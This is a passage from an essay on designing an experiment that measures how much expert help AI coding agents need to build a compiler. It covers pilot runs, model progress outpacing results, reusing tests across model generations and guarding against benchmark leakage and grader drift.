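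Researchers could also test an agent on a single component, such as the register allocator, for an existing compiler. A run would take hours instead of weeks, so a hundred runs would be practical, and the effect of an expert's advice on that component would be easy to measure. But experts contribute a lot by deciding how the components fit together, which is already decided in an existing compiler, so these tests would tend to underestimate the value of expert help.

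Before spending a million dollars, the researchers should try the task a few times at the lowest level of help. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recommends testing any benchmark by giving an agent a hard example and seeing how far it gets. If five runs with only a specification all produce good compilers, the money would be better spent on a harder task than on hiring 28 engineers for this one.

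### Would the answer be out of date on arrival?

One objection is that the models will have changed before the results are out. If the experiment takes six months to prepare, run and grade, the length of task that models can complete will more than triple in that time, assuming the doubling time in METR's November report holds. Progress may also be speeding up. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks.

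A finding that Fable 5.2 needs expert direction would be poor evidence that its successor does. But the same is true of every project described so far, and those projects can't even show whether the models they used needed it. Burnham argues that a benchmark which models already solve completely on the day of its release is still useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also points to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, which took great effort to write and lasted about two years.

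Most of the preparation can also be reused. Once the tests, simulator and grading rules exist, researchers can repeat the two lowest levels with a new model without any supervisors. Repeating them every few months would show when the success rate with tests alone passes the threshold. Until then, the researchers would repeat the human-directed levels less often, perhaps once a year.

The order in which agents stop needing each kind of expert help may change more slowly than their success rates. They might stop needing design advice while still depending on expert-written tests, or the reverse. Either result would help companies decide whom to hire and universities decide what to teach.

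Reusing the test would create two problems. The processor's manual will eventually leak, or companies will train new models on the records of old runs, so the researchers should design a family of processors from the start and use a new one in each round. Human graders may also become stricter as they get used to better code. To correct for that, each round could include a few compilers from the first round, which should get the same grades as before.
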